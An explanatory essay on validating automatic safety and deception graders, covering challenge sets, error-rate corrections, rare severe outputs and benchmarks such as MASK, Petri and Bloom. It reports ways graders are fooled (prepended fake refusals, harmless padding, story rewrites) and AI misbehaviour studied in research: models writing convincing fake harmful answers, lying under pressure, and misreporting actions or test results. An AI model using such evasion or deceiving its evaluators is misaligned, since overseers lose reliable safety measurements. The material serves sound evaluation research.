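WMT runs its challenge sets as a contest between two groups. In 2026, "breakers" had until 16 July to submit examples that they expected metrics to score wrongly. The organisers added these to the main test data, the "builders" scored all of it with their metrics, and the breakers received the scores to analyse. A safety team can copy this arrangement by having someone other than the grader's developer write the examples.

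The WMT25 challenge sets exposed several weaknesses in automatic scorers. CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these high scores. GAMBIT+ contains pairs of translations that differ only in a worker's gender, which the source text does not specify. All ten scorers analysed scored the two versions significantly differently, and Lavie and colleagues report average gaps from under 4% to over 100% of the normalised score. In another set, some scorers gave unexpected scores to empty text.

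A team testing a safety grader needs two kinds of pair. In the first kind, the two texts differ only in harm. For example, the team might remove the crucial step from a working set of dangerous instructions, which should lower the grader's harm score. In the second kind, the texts differ only in style, and the score should stay the same. The style pairs are not enough on their own, because a grader that calls everything harmless would pass all of them.

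### Changing the style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the responses in each style, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each of four specialised graders missed.

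| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, rose by 24 percentage points for stories. WildGuard's five extra misses could be due to chance.

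A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate also fell for stories, from 22% to 14%. If two models each respond harmfully to 20% of prompts and only one writes in a narrative style, the classifier is expected to label 24% of the narrative model's responses harmful, compared with 35% of the other model's. The narrative model would need a true harm rate of about 42% to receive the same graded rate as the other model. These figures are rough because each error rate comes from only 50 responses.

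Eiras and colleagues also left the responses intact and added harmless text before and after them. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four graders on the original responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones once this text was added.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 general-purpose language models on choosing the safer of two responses. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 97% or 98% of comparisons (the paper gives both figures). Command R favoured the version without the apology, by 49% on the same measure, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

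The apology mattered much less in a second test, where the responses came from two different models and the researchers added apologies to one model's responses. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, and by less with all the others. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison, so the 98% in the first test is evidence of a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one.

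In the second test, the order of the responses mattered more than the apology and changed win rates by up to 29 points. A team whose grader compares pairs should therefore run every pair in both orders.

The graders that agreed best with people were not consistently the least sensitive to such features, so a team has to measure both agreement and sensitivity. Taking the majority vote of three graders with opposing biases helped, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected the result.

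The apology test assumes that an opening such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" has no effect on safety, but some people might reasonably find the response slightly safer with it. Eiras and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting new human labels, and a team that builds its own pairs should do the same.

### Newer graders

Newer graders resist these tricks better, though not all do. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed sentences to 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged. They also ran each grader repeatedly on the same inputs to see how often its verdict changed. The table shows how many of each grader's correct "unsafe" verdicts became "safe" after two of the additions.

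| Grader | Opening with "I can't help with that" | Claiming it is for a university course | Changes on repeated grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini did much better with a shorter prompt that told it to grade only usable harmful content, even though its general prompt already warned that a refusal followed by harmful details is unsafe. Grading each response three times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, lowering the figure from 19.9% to 18.2%.

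The two additions in the table make claims, so they arguably change more than style. Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or moral reflection, altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for the other language models.

The errors were uneven across models, which is the most worrying result for anyone ranking them. The false refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of Vicuna's responses and 26% of Llama 2's, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding it to every model's responses would therefore make Vicuna look safer relative to the GPT models. Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that any ranking changed, because the graders rated nearly all the harmful responses unsafe and the order of the four models was unstable even without the additions.

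*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) kept the text the same and changed the rubric, giving 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, safety definitions that departed from the usual ones. The graders mostly applied their existing standard of what is unsafe instead. A grader that ignores the rubric will still agree with human raters if the rubric matches what it learned in training, so high agreement doesn't show that it follows the rubric. A team with an unusual policy should include examples that its rubric allows but most rubrics forbid, and examples that its rubric forbids but most allow.

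The same graders did use new facts. When Alloula and colleagues gave them explanations of recent slang and events that appeared in a request, the graders' F1 rose by 0.06 on average. As a control, they shuffled the explanations, and the mismatched explanations had no notable effect. Most of this work concerned users' requests, but the results for models' responses were similar.

### How often the failures occur

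The main objection to challenge sets is that they are artificial. Few models open a bomb recipe with a false refusal, so a grader that fails on such a response may never have to grade one in practice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's two tests partly support this objection, because the bias was 98% on artificial pairs but at most 15 points in the second test, which compared real models. The second test was still partly artificial, since it added an apology to every response from one model, which no real model would do.

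A challenge set measures how strongly a feature affects the grader. To estimate the effect on a ranking, a team also has to count how often the feature occurs in each model's harmful responses. Suppose an opening refusal makes a grader miss 20% of the harm it would otherwise catch, and 30% of one model's harmful responses open this way but only 5% of another's. The grader's true positive rates for the two models would then differ by at most 5 percentage points. If both models respond harmfully to 10% of prompts, their graded rates would differ by at most half a percentage point.

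The effect can be much larger for an attack that usually succeeds and makes every harmful response open with a refusal. Someone who optimises against the grader may also make a rare failure common, so a feature's current frequency is a poor guide to how much an attacker could exploit it.

Real responses that have already fooled graders, like those in the stress-test set from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are less artificial, but they don't show how often a grader fails in ordinary use either. A challenge set is better for finding failures too rare to show up in a random sample and for checking whether a change to the grader's prompt has fixed them.

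## Absolute harm rates and rare severe outputs

A grader that reports exactly half of each model's human-rated harm rate ranks the models perfectly. If the human-rated rates are 2%, 4% and 8%, the grader reports 1%, 2% and 4%, so the correlation is 1 and every pair is in the right order. But a developer who uses this grader to release only models with a harm rate below 3% would release the model with the 4% rate, because the grader reports its rate as 2%. Such decisions are common. Google's guidance for developers, for example, describes safety evaluations during training that compare a model with its launch criteria.

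Without human labels, no amount of grading can establish how often a model is harmful. A graded rate of 3% could come from a perfect grader and a true rate of 3%, from a grader that misses half the harm and a true rate of 6%, or from false alarms on a model that is never harmful. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a grader gives yes-or-no labels, has the same error rates on every model and is more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one, its labels alone are enough to rank the models, but not to find their absolute rates.

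With three or more severity levels, a grader that treats all models alike may still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose harmless responses score 1, mildly harmful ones 2 and severely harmful ones 3, and a grader recognises all harm but never gives more than 2. Model A gives mildly harmful responses to 10% of prompts, and model B gives severely harmful ones to 8%. The grader's averages are 1.10 for A and 1.08 for B, which makes B look safer, but the true averages are 1.10 for A and 1.16 for B.

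### Correcting the graded rate

For yes-or-no labels, the formula given earlier was graded rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

true rate = (graded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same correction can be applied to a grader's flag rate. If a grader flags 3% of a model's responses and has a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 80%, the corrected rate of harmful responses is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%. Of the 300 flags in 10,000 responses, about 197 would be false alarms.

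The same grader would overstate low harm rates and understate high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is 9.1% for this grader. If a team validated the grader on a model with that harm rate, the graded rate would be exactly right. On a model with a true rate of 1%, the graded rate would be 2.8%.

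The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. Suppose the FPR of 2% came from 6 flags among 300 harmless responses. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With an FPR of 0.7%, the corrected rate is 2.9%. With an FPR of 3% or more, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the formula gives zero or a negative number. So the corrected rate of 1.3% could be anything from 0 to about 2.9%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other two inputs.

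Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes all three. If *g* is the graded rate over *n* responses, *h* is the corrected rate, and people labelled *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful responses to measure the error rates,

variance = [g(1 − g)/n + (1 − h)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + h² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 10,000 graded responses and human labels for 300 harmless and 30 harmful responses, the false positive rate contributes 94% of the variance. Grading another 100,000 responses or finding more harmful examples would hardly reduce it. When harm is rare, nearly all the extra human labels should go to harmless responses.

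A bootstrap can also give an interval for the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. Its classifier had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled the papers and both error rates 10,000 times and applied the formula each time. When the share of pairs labelled similar fell below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%, they set the estimate to zero. A team that does this should still report the upper end of the interval, since an estimate of zero doesn't show that a model is safe.

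For a release decision, *Noisy but Valid* builds the uncertainty into the limit itself. After converting the limit to a graded rate, as described earlier, it lowers the result by 1.645 standard errors, so that a model exactly at the true limit has about a 5% chance of passing. With the grader and sample sizes above:

| Limit on the true rate | Same limit as a graded rate | Graded rate needed to pass |
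| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.9% | Below 4.4% |
| 2% | 3.6% | Below 2.2% |

The model with a graded rate of 3% passes the first limit and fails the second, even though its corrected rate is 1.3%. It might well pass the second with more labels. The method relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* suggests using exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds then. The paper also warns against choosing a grader and measuring its error rates on the same human labels, because the chosen grader's error rates will look lower than they are.

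### Borrowing error rates from another model

A grader's error rates can differ between models, so reusing rates measured on one model because labels are expensive can bias the estimate for the next. Grader 2 from the earlier example had an FPR of 8% on model X and 2% on model Y, and a TPR of 90% on both. The true harm rates are 5% for X and 10% for Y. Correcting both models with the error rates from Y gives 11.5% for X and 10% for Y. Correcting X with its own error rates gives 5%.

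Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut of sharing error rates between models. The correction divides by Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, especially for weak graders, whose J is small. In one simulation where J was 0.3 on the first model, sharing the error rates gave a worse comparison than not correcting at all once J on the second model reached 0.6.

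Gaps that large occur. When Gemma 4 31B marked biology answers, its J was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. On mathematics, the two J values were 0.64 and 0.67.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. If a grader has the same error rates on both models, the interval for the difference should include zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the error rates are the same, however, because different error rates can produce the same J. For example, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on one model, and 80% and 0% on another, has a J of 0.8 on both. If neither model produced any harmful outputs, the graded harm rate would be 10% for the first and 0% for the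 second.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates and corrects the harm rate directly, in the same way that Gao and colleagues corrected the difference between two translation systems. The estimate is

graded rate on all responses + (human rate − graded rate) on the human-labelled sample

Suppose the grader flags 3.0% of 10,000 responses. People label a random 1,000 of the model's responses and find 15 harmful, while the grader flags 34 of the same 1,000. The grader's rate was 1.9 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimated harm rate is 3.0 − 1.9, or 1.1%.

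| | Rogan–Gladen | PPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people's labels measure | TPR and FPR | The gap between the human and graded rates |
| What has to stay the same | Both error rates | The gap |
| Which responses people can label | A set with any share of harmful responses, if the grader errs on it at the same rates | A random sample of this model's responses, or a weighted one |

PPI can be badly wrong when the labelled sample doesn't represent the responses being measured. Many safety teams have a labelled set that is about half harmful. The grader with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% would flag 41% of such a set, 9 points below the true rate. PPI would then add 9 points to a graded rate of 3% and report 12% for a model whose true rate is 1.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, because it stays correct when only the share of harmful responses changes. That is a strong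 condition. If the labelled set contains unusually blatant harm, the TPR measured on it will be too high for ordinary responses.

When people can label a random sample of the model's own responses, PPI is the better choice of the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance in large samples is always smaller than Rogan–Gladen's. A refinement called PPI++ does better still by deciding how far to trust the grader:

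human rate on the sample + λ × (graded rate on all responses − graded rate on the sample)

At λ = 0 the estimator does not use the grader, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The team picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. For the example grader, that λ is about 0.34.

### How many human labels a grader saves

The table below compares the methods for that grader at a true harm rate of 1.3%, assuming the grader has labelled an unlimited number of responses.

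| Method | Standard error with 1,000 human labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 used alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0.36 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.59 points | 2,780 |
| PPI | 0.47 points | 1,740 |
| PPI++ | 0.31 points | 740 |
| Human labels alone, with 22% from flagged responses, weighted | 0.20 points | 320 |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse here than human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen would do better only if the grader's FPR were below about 0.6%. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

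*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than the fraction *r*² given earlier, where *r* is now the correlation between human labels and the grader's labels on single responses. When the grader agrees with people no more often than the tested model responds correctly, *r*² is at most one half, so the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many responses it grades.

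Dorner and colleagues considered a new model that is better at a task than its judge. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chat responses, they saw larger savings only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. In safety testing, a response is right if it is harmless, so the limit can apply even when the grader is much more capable than the model. A model with a harm rate of 1.3% gets 98.7% of responses right, while the example grader agrees with people on 97.8%. For the limit to rise above a factor of two, a grader has to make fewer mistakes than there are harmful responses, which means agreeing with people more often than a grader that calls everything harmless. If it made a quarter as many mistakes as there are harmful responses, the limit would be a factor of eight.

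The method in the last row of the table can do better than the proof allows because the proof assumes that people label a random sample. But its estimate, like the one from the weighted sample described earlier, depends on very few missed cases. Of the 780 unflagged responses that people would read, about two would be harmful. A team could easily find none and underestimate the harm rate, so it needs an interval that stays valid for very small counts.

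Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. They estimate the harm rate, TPR and FPR together, keeping each error rate inside a 75% interval computed from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they split responses by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. However, a 75% interval will miss the true error rate fairly often, and a reliable upper limit is more useful for a release decision than a slightly better estimate.

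### When the worst outputs are rare

An estimated harm rate can be correct even if the grader misses the most severe responses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful and 20 of those are severe, such as working instructions for a weapon. A grader that catches 400 of the 500 has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% whether it catches all 20 severe responses or none.

A scorer can have high soft pairwise accuracy and still be poor at detecting disastrous translations. At WMT25, TASER-No-Ref, a scorer built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had an average soft pairwise accuracy of 0.833, near the top. But Lavie and colleagues report that its F1 for detecting disastrous English-to-Serbian translations was only 23%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human annotator. An F1 of 23% could mean, for example, that a scorer finds half of the disasters but 85% of its flags are wrong.

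A major cause of the disasters was that some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. Such a translation can be fluent and accurate, so a scorer that mainly measures meaning would probably rate it highly. The automatic filter that helped select systems for human rating had also flagged no major problem with these systems. A safety grader could likewise miss a severe harm that its rubric doesn't mention, while doing well on everything else.

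A lack of flags does not prove safety. If a grader flags nothing in 300 responses, the true flag rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no flags (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate after zero flags in *n* responses is about 3/*n*. The limit on the harm rate is higher because the grader misses some severe responses. In this example, the harm rate could be 1.2% if the grader catches 80% of them, or 2% if it catches half.

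With a perfect grader, it therefore takes about 3,000 responses to show that a severe output occurs less than once in 1,000 responses, and about 300,000 to show that it occurs less than once in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities down to one in a billion, which ordinary sampling cannot measure. A model that gives ten million responses a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about ten times a day.

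For severe outputs, recall (the TPR on severe responses alone), reported with the number of cases, is more useful than agreement or average scores. A grader that catches 18 of 20 severe cases has a recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, a team needs at least 29 severe cases, even if the grader misses none. Random sampling will rarely supply that many, so most will have to come from past incidents and deliberate attacks. The measured recall will then apply only to similar cases.

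The second is precision at the operating threshold, the cut-off that the team will actually use. If one response in 1,000 is severe and the grader catches 90% of them, 100,000 responses would give:

| FPR | Severe responses flagged | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

All three graders classify about 99% or more of responses correctly, but reviewers using the first would have to read 12 flagged responses to find one severe one. That may be acceptable when a missed case could lead to deaths and reviewers have time to read a thousand responses. The first grader would be poorly suited to blocking responses automatically.

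To estimate the rates of rarer events, researchers try to avoid sampling outputs in proportion to their probability. *Estimating Rare Events* describes a method that splits an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give an overall probability of one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines model steering with standard rare-event statistics. This method needed 5% of the samples that plain sampling would take.

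These methods reduce the number of responses a team has to generate, but the team still needs a way to decide which ones are harmful. With a true rate of one in a million, a grader with an FPR of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 100 harmless responses for every harmful one. A search that steers towards high grader scores may also select for the grader's mistakes, as attacks optimised against a grader can. People should therefore read the responses that determine the estimate, which is feasible because there are few of them.

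## Graders of deception, where human raters are a weak standard

Human raters often cannot detect deception just by reading a response, because the right label depends on what the model had reason to believe and on facts that the response may not contain. If a customer-service model says that a refund can only be store credit, the statement could be true, an honest mistake or a lie, and the wording would be the same in each case. Judging a recipe for a toxin is different, because a chemist can tell whether it would work by reading it.

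*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates lies from mistakes in tests of software work. Some of its requests are impossible, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. A model counts as deceptive if it recognises the problem and still claims success, but as merely mistaken if it never notices. In the other requests, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for example by inventing test results. People can judge those responses from the text, much as they judge other harmful help, but they are much less able to judge whether a model is deceiving its own user.

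People are barely better than chance at spotting lies, even those told by other people, according to research from 2006 cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). The text itself may contain too little evidence of deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested detectors on arguments in which a lie could be factually correct, and detectors that did well on other data fell to near chance. Language models classified most of the texts as honest and relied on cues such as whether the claims were correct. If human raters use the same cues, they will miss the same lies.

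### Perfect agreement on the wrong ranking

Suppose three models give 100 responses each, and the raters and the grader both catch all the clumsy deceptions but miss all the subtle ones.

| Model | J | K | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy deceptions | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Subtle deceptions | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| All deceptions | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| Deceptions that raters and grader find | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Share found | 100% | 38% | 7% |

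The grader and the raters agree on every response, so kappa and pairwise accuracy are both 1. Both rank L as the most honest model and J as the least, when in fact L is the least honest and J the most. The human ceiling would not reveal the error, because a second group of raters with the same blind spot would also agree perfectly. Measuring error rates separately for each model would not reveal it either, because every rate would be zero when measured against the human labels.

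Raters would have to catch more than 40% of the subtle deceptions to rank all three models correctly. As with a grader's errors, missed deceptions can reverse the ranking only if raters miss a larger share for some models than for others. Here the most deceptive model is also the subtlest, which is plausible if more capable models are better at deceiving.

### How researchers have validated deception graders

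Researchers usually validate these graders on a small human-labelled sample too. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) does it for an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for whatever behaviour a researcher describes. Agreement figures also come from *LH-Deception* (2025) on long interactions, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), *Lies We Can See* (2026) on a game with a hidden impostor, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) on persuasion and deception between models.

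| Source | What people labelled | Agreement between people and grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ren and colleagues | 150 examples | 86.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | Spearman's ρ of 0.86 |
| *LH-Deception* | 155 rounds from 10 interactions | Kappa of 0.73 |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | 50 responses | 86%, kappa of 0.72 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 48 game logs | Kappa of 0.71 |
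| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 300 transcripts | Kappa of 0.45 |

All of these figures measure item-level agreement, and most of the samples are too small to also test rankings. Ren and colleagues evaluated 30 models, so their 150 examples average about five per model. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a game between several models, had annotators label three runs for each model under test.

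The Bloom figure probably overstates the grader's performance a little. It is for Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 graders, and Gupta and colleagues had refined the grading prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four transcripts.

Human raters sometimes agree with each other less than with the grader. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the kappa between two crowd workers was only 0.27, compared with 0.45 between the workers and the grader. Experts can agree much more closely. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in deception research labelled 600 scenarios, and their kappa was 0.87 for the model's reasoning and 0.84 for its responses, though only 0.55 for responses about education. Those figures are good evidence that the specialists applied the definition in the same way, but they don't measure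 how many deceptions both missed.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for its grader on deceptive responses, measured against the majority human label. That score excludes responses that people marked as unclear, which are probably the hardest cases. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has true labels for the responses, so agreement between graders does not establish that they are accurate.

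In Petri, another Anthropic tool, one model plays the user and simulates a situation, and other models grade the transcript for deception and other traits. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three graders each scored 362 transcripts per model. The report compares models but gives no figure for the graders' agreement with human raters, and it warns that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another.

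People read some Petri transcripts. When Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, the researchers read its transcripts and found that it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them. That is good evidence that the high score reflects real deception. But Anthropic's original announcement describes graders passing the most concerning transcripts to people, who would therefore not see any deception the graders missed. Two of the three graders, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the models being tested.

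Bloom comes closer to testing rankings. It ranked four Claude models for self-preference in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. This is a useful check on consistency, but the comparison was not with human raters, and Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom example transcripts that imitated the earlier test.

### Answers that only sound harmful

Deception can also spoil an evaluation of harm. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some models respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but are useless because of subtle errors. More capable models were better at writing these answers, which fooled every grader in the study that reads only the model's output.

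According to a summary of the study on Paper Notes, the researchers told models to write convincing but flawed answers, then gave the answers to eight graders. Even StrongREJECT, which ranked attacks well in the study by Souly and colleagues, failed to tell the flawed answers from real help when it ran on GPT-5-mini. People without expertise could not tell whether a chemical formula would work either, so validating the graders against ordinary raters would probably have confirmed the graders' mistakes.

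The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose 100 dangerous requests produce these responses:

| | Model M | Model N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Working instructions | 10 | 5 |
| Convincing fakes | 0 | 35 |
| Harm rate from a grader that believes the fakes | 10% | 40% |
| Share of responses with working instructions | 10% | 5% |

The grader makes N look four times as harmful as M, although N gives working instructions half as often. A developer concerned about honesty might still prefer M, since N deceived its users 35 times.

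The experiment with the eight graders doesn't show how often fakes occur in ordinary testing, because the researchers asked for the fakes. In a separate experiment, they made more than 80 models choose between refusing, helping and faking. According to Paper Notes, Grok 3 rarely faked and Grok 4 often did. Panfilov and colleagues found such differences hard to predict even within one family of models, so a developer can't assume that fakes affect two successive versions equally.

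### Comparing a statement with the model's belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, but lack them. Smith et al. consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

One alternative to asking people whether a response is deceptive is to find out separately what the model believes. MASK works like this:

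1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. Neutral questions ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. A language model reads each reply and records what it asserts about the fact.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they conflict, the example counts as a lie. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs do not.

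This makes human labels much more useful, because people only have to read each reply and check what it asserts, rather than detect a lie. The 86.4% agreement has a 95% interval of about 80% to 91%. If the method were wrong on 13.6% of examples from every model, its errors could explain at most 27 points of the 36-point gap between Grok 2, which lied on 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied on 27%. The same errors could easily reverse the order of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which are 1.4 points apart.

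Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases. This gives the labels some independent support, though a model that lies once may lie again when asked about it.

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so a model can mislead by omission without penalty. It also infers intent to deceive from the scenario's design instead of checking for it in each response. Ren and colleagues avoid most of the debate over whether language models have beliefs by defining a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. But a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure will look honest.

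Differences in knowledge can also distort a ranking. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 50% of examples and lies on 50% of those, while another has them on 90% and lies on 40% of those. The second model's overall lie rate is higher (36% against 25%), even though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief. A team should report both the overall rate and the rate on examples where the model has a consistent belief.

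*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a test called KnownLieBench, which checks what a model knows before measuring whether it lies. The model reads a company's policy and a customer's record, then states what the customer is owed. Its later conversation with that customer counts only if this answer is correct. In the paper's training experiments, Llama 3.1 8B passed this check about 70% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B at least 96%. Without the check, many of Llama's mistakes could have been counted as lies. The check covers only what the customer is owed, so an invented fee could still be an honest error. To allow for this, the researchers also measured how often models make false claims with no incentive to deceive.

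Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, likewise measure inconsistency between a model's belief and its stated answer, using harmless prompts on 16 models. For most models, the inconsistency score rose with task difficulty. Difficult tasks also cause ordinary inconsistency, so this result alone would be weak evidence of deception. But a second score, for bias towards a hidden objective, rose in parallel, which makes random error a less likely explanation.

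### Models with a known behaviour

Researchers can also create a model whose behaviour they know in advance. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models ten different system prompts, each designed to produce one unusual behaviour, and hid the prompts from the grader. Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they saw that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the grader was right not to separate them.

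This is a system-level test, since each pair has an expected order that doesn't depend on human raters. The test is easy, because an instruction to behave oddly usually produces a large difference. Anthropic has also tested whether its audits catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, but success there is weak evidence that the audits would catch a model that hides its aims.

A team can plant known deceptions to measure how often human raters miss them, as well as how often the grader does. Suppose a team mixes 40 subtle deceptions into the responses that the raters read. The raters miss 30, the grader misses 28, and 26 are missed by both. If the misses were independent, both would miss only about 21, so the raters and the grader tend to miss the same deceptions. High agreement on the team's other responses may therefore come partly from shared misses. These results apply only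 to deceptions like the planted ones, and a team can't easily plant a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

### Action logs and answers that people can check

A log of what a model did can show whether its account is false. If a coding model reports that every test passed but the log contains three failures, a grader can tell that the report is false without judging its tone. KnownLieBench checks outcomes the same way. It uses the simulated company's records to determine whether the customer got the refund, so a model gets no credit for merely saying it has paid.

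The log also has to show that the model had the relevant information before a false report can be called deceptive. A model that opened the failed test results and then reported success is a much clearer case of deception than one whose software returned the wrong message. Logs don't help check claims about the outside world or about the model's reasons, and they miss actions the system did not record.

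Where no log exists, researchers can choose tasks with checkable answers. Panfilov and colleagues used such tasks to validate linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. According to Paper Notes, the tasks included maths problems rewritten with harmful themes, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. The probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers to dangerous requests and fewer than 5% of responses to ordinary ones. A probe may catch deception that someone reading the text would miss, but it requires access to the model's internals, and success on maths problems does not guarantee that it will detect other kinds of deception.

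### What human ratings can still test

Human ratings can test whether a grader applies its rubric as intended, even if they can't reveal a model's hidden beliefs. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, people confirmed 77% of the grader's flags for attempted persuasion but only 43% of its flags for refusal. The team needed to know about this disagreement over "refusal" before comparing refusal rates, whether it was the grader or the raters who had misunderstood the term.

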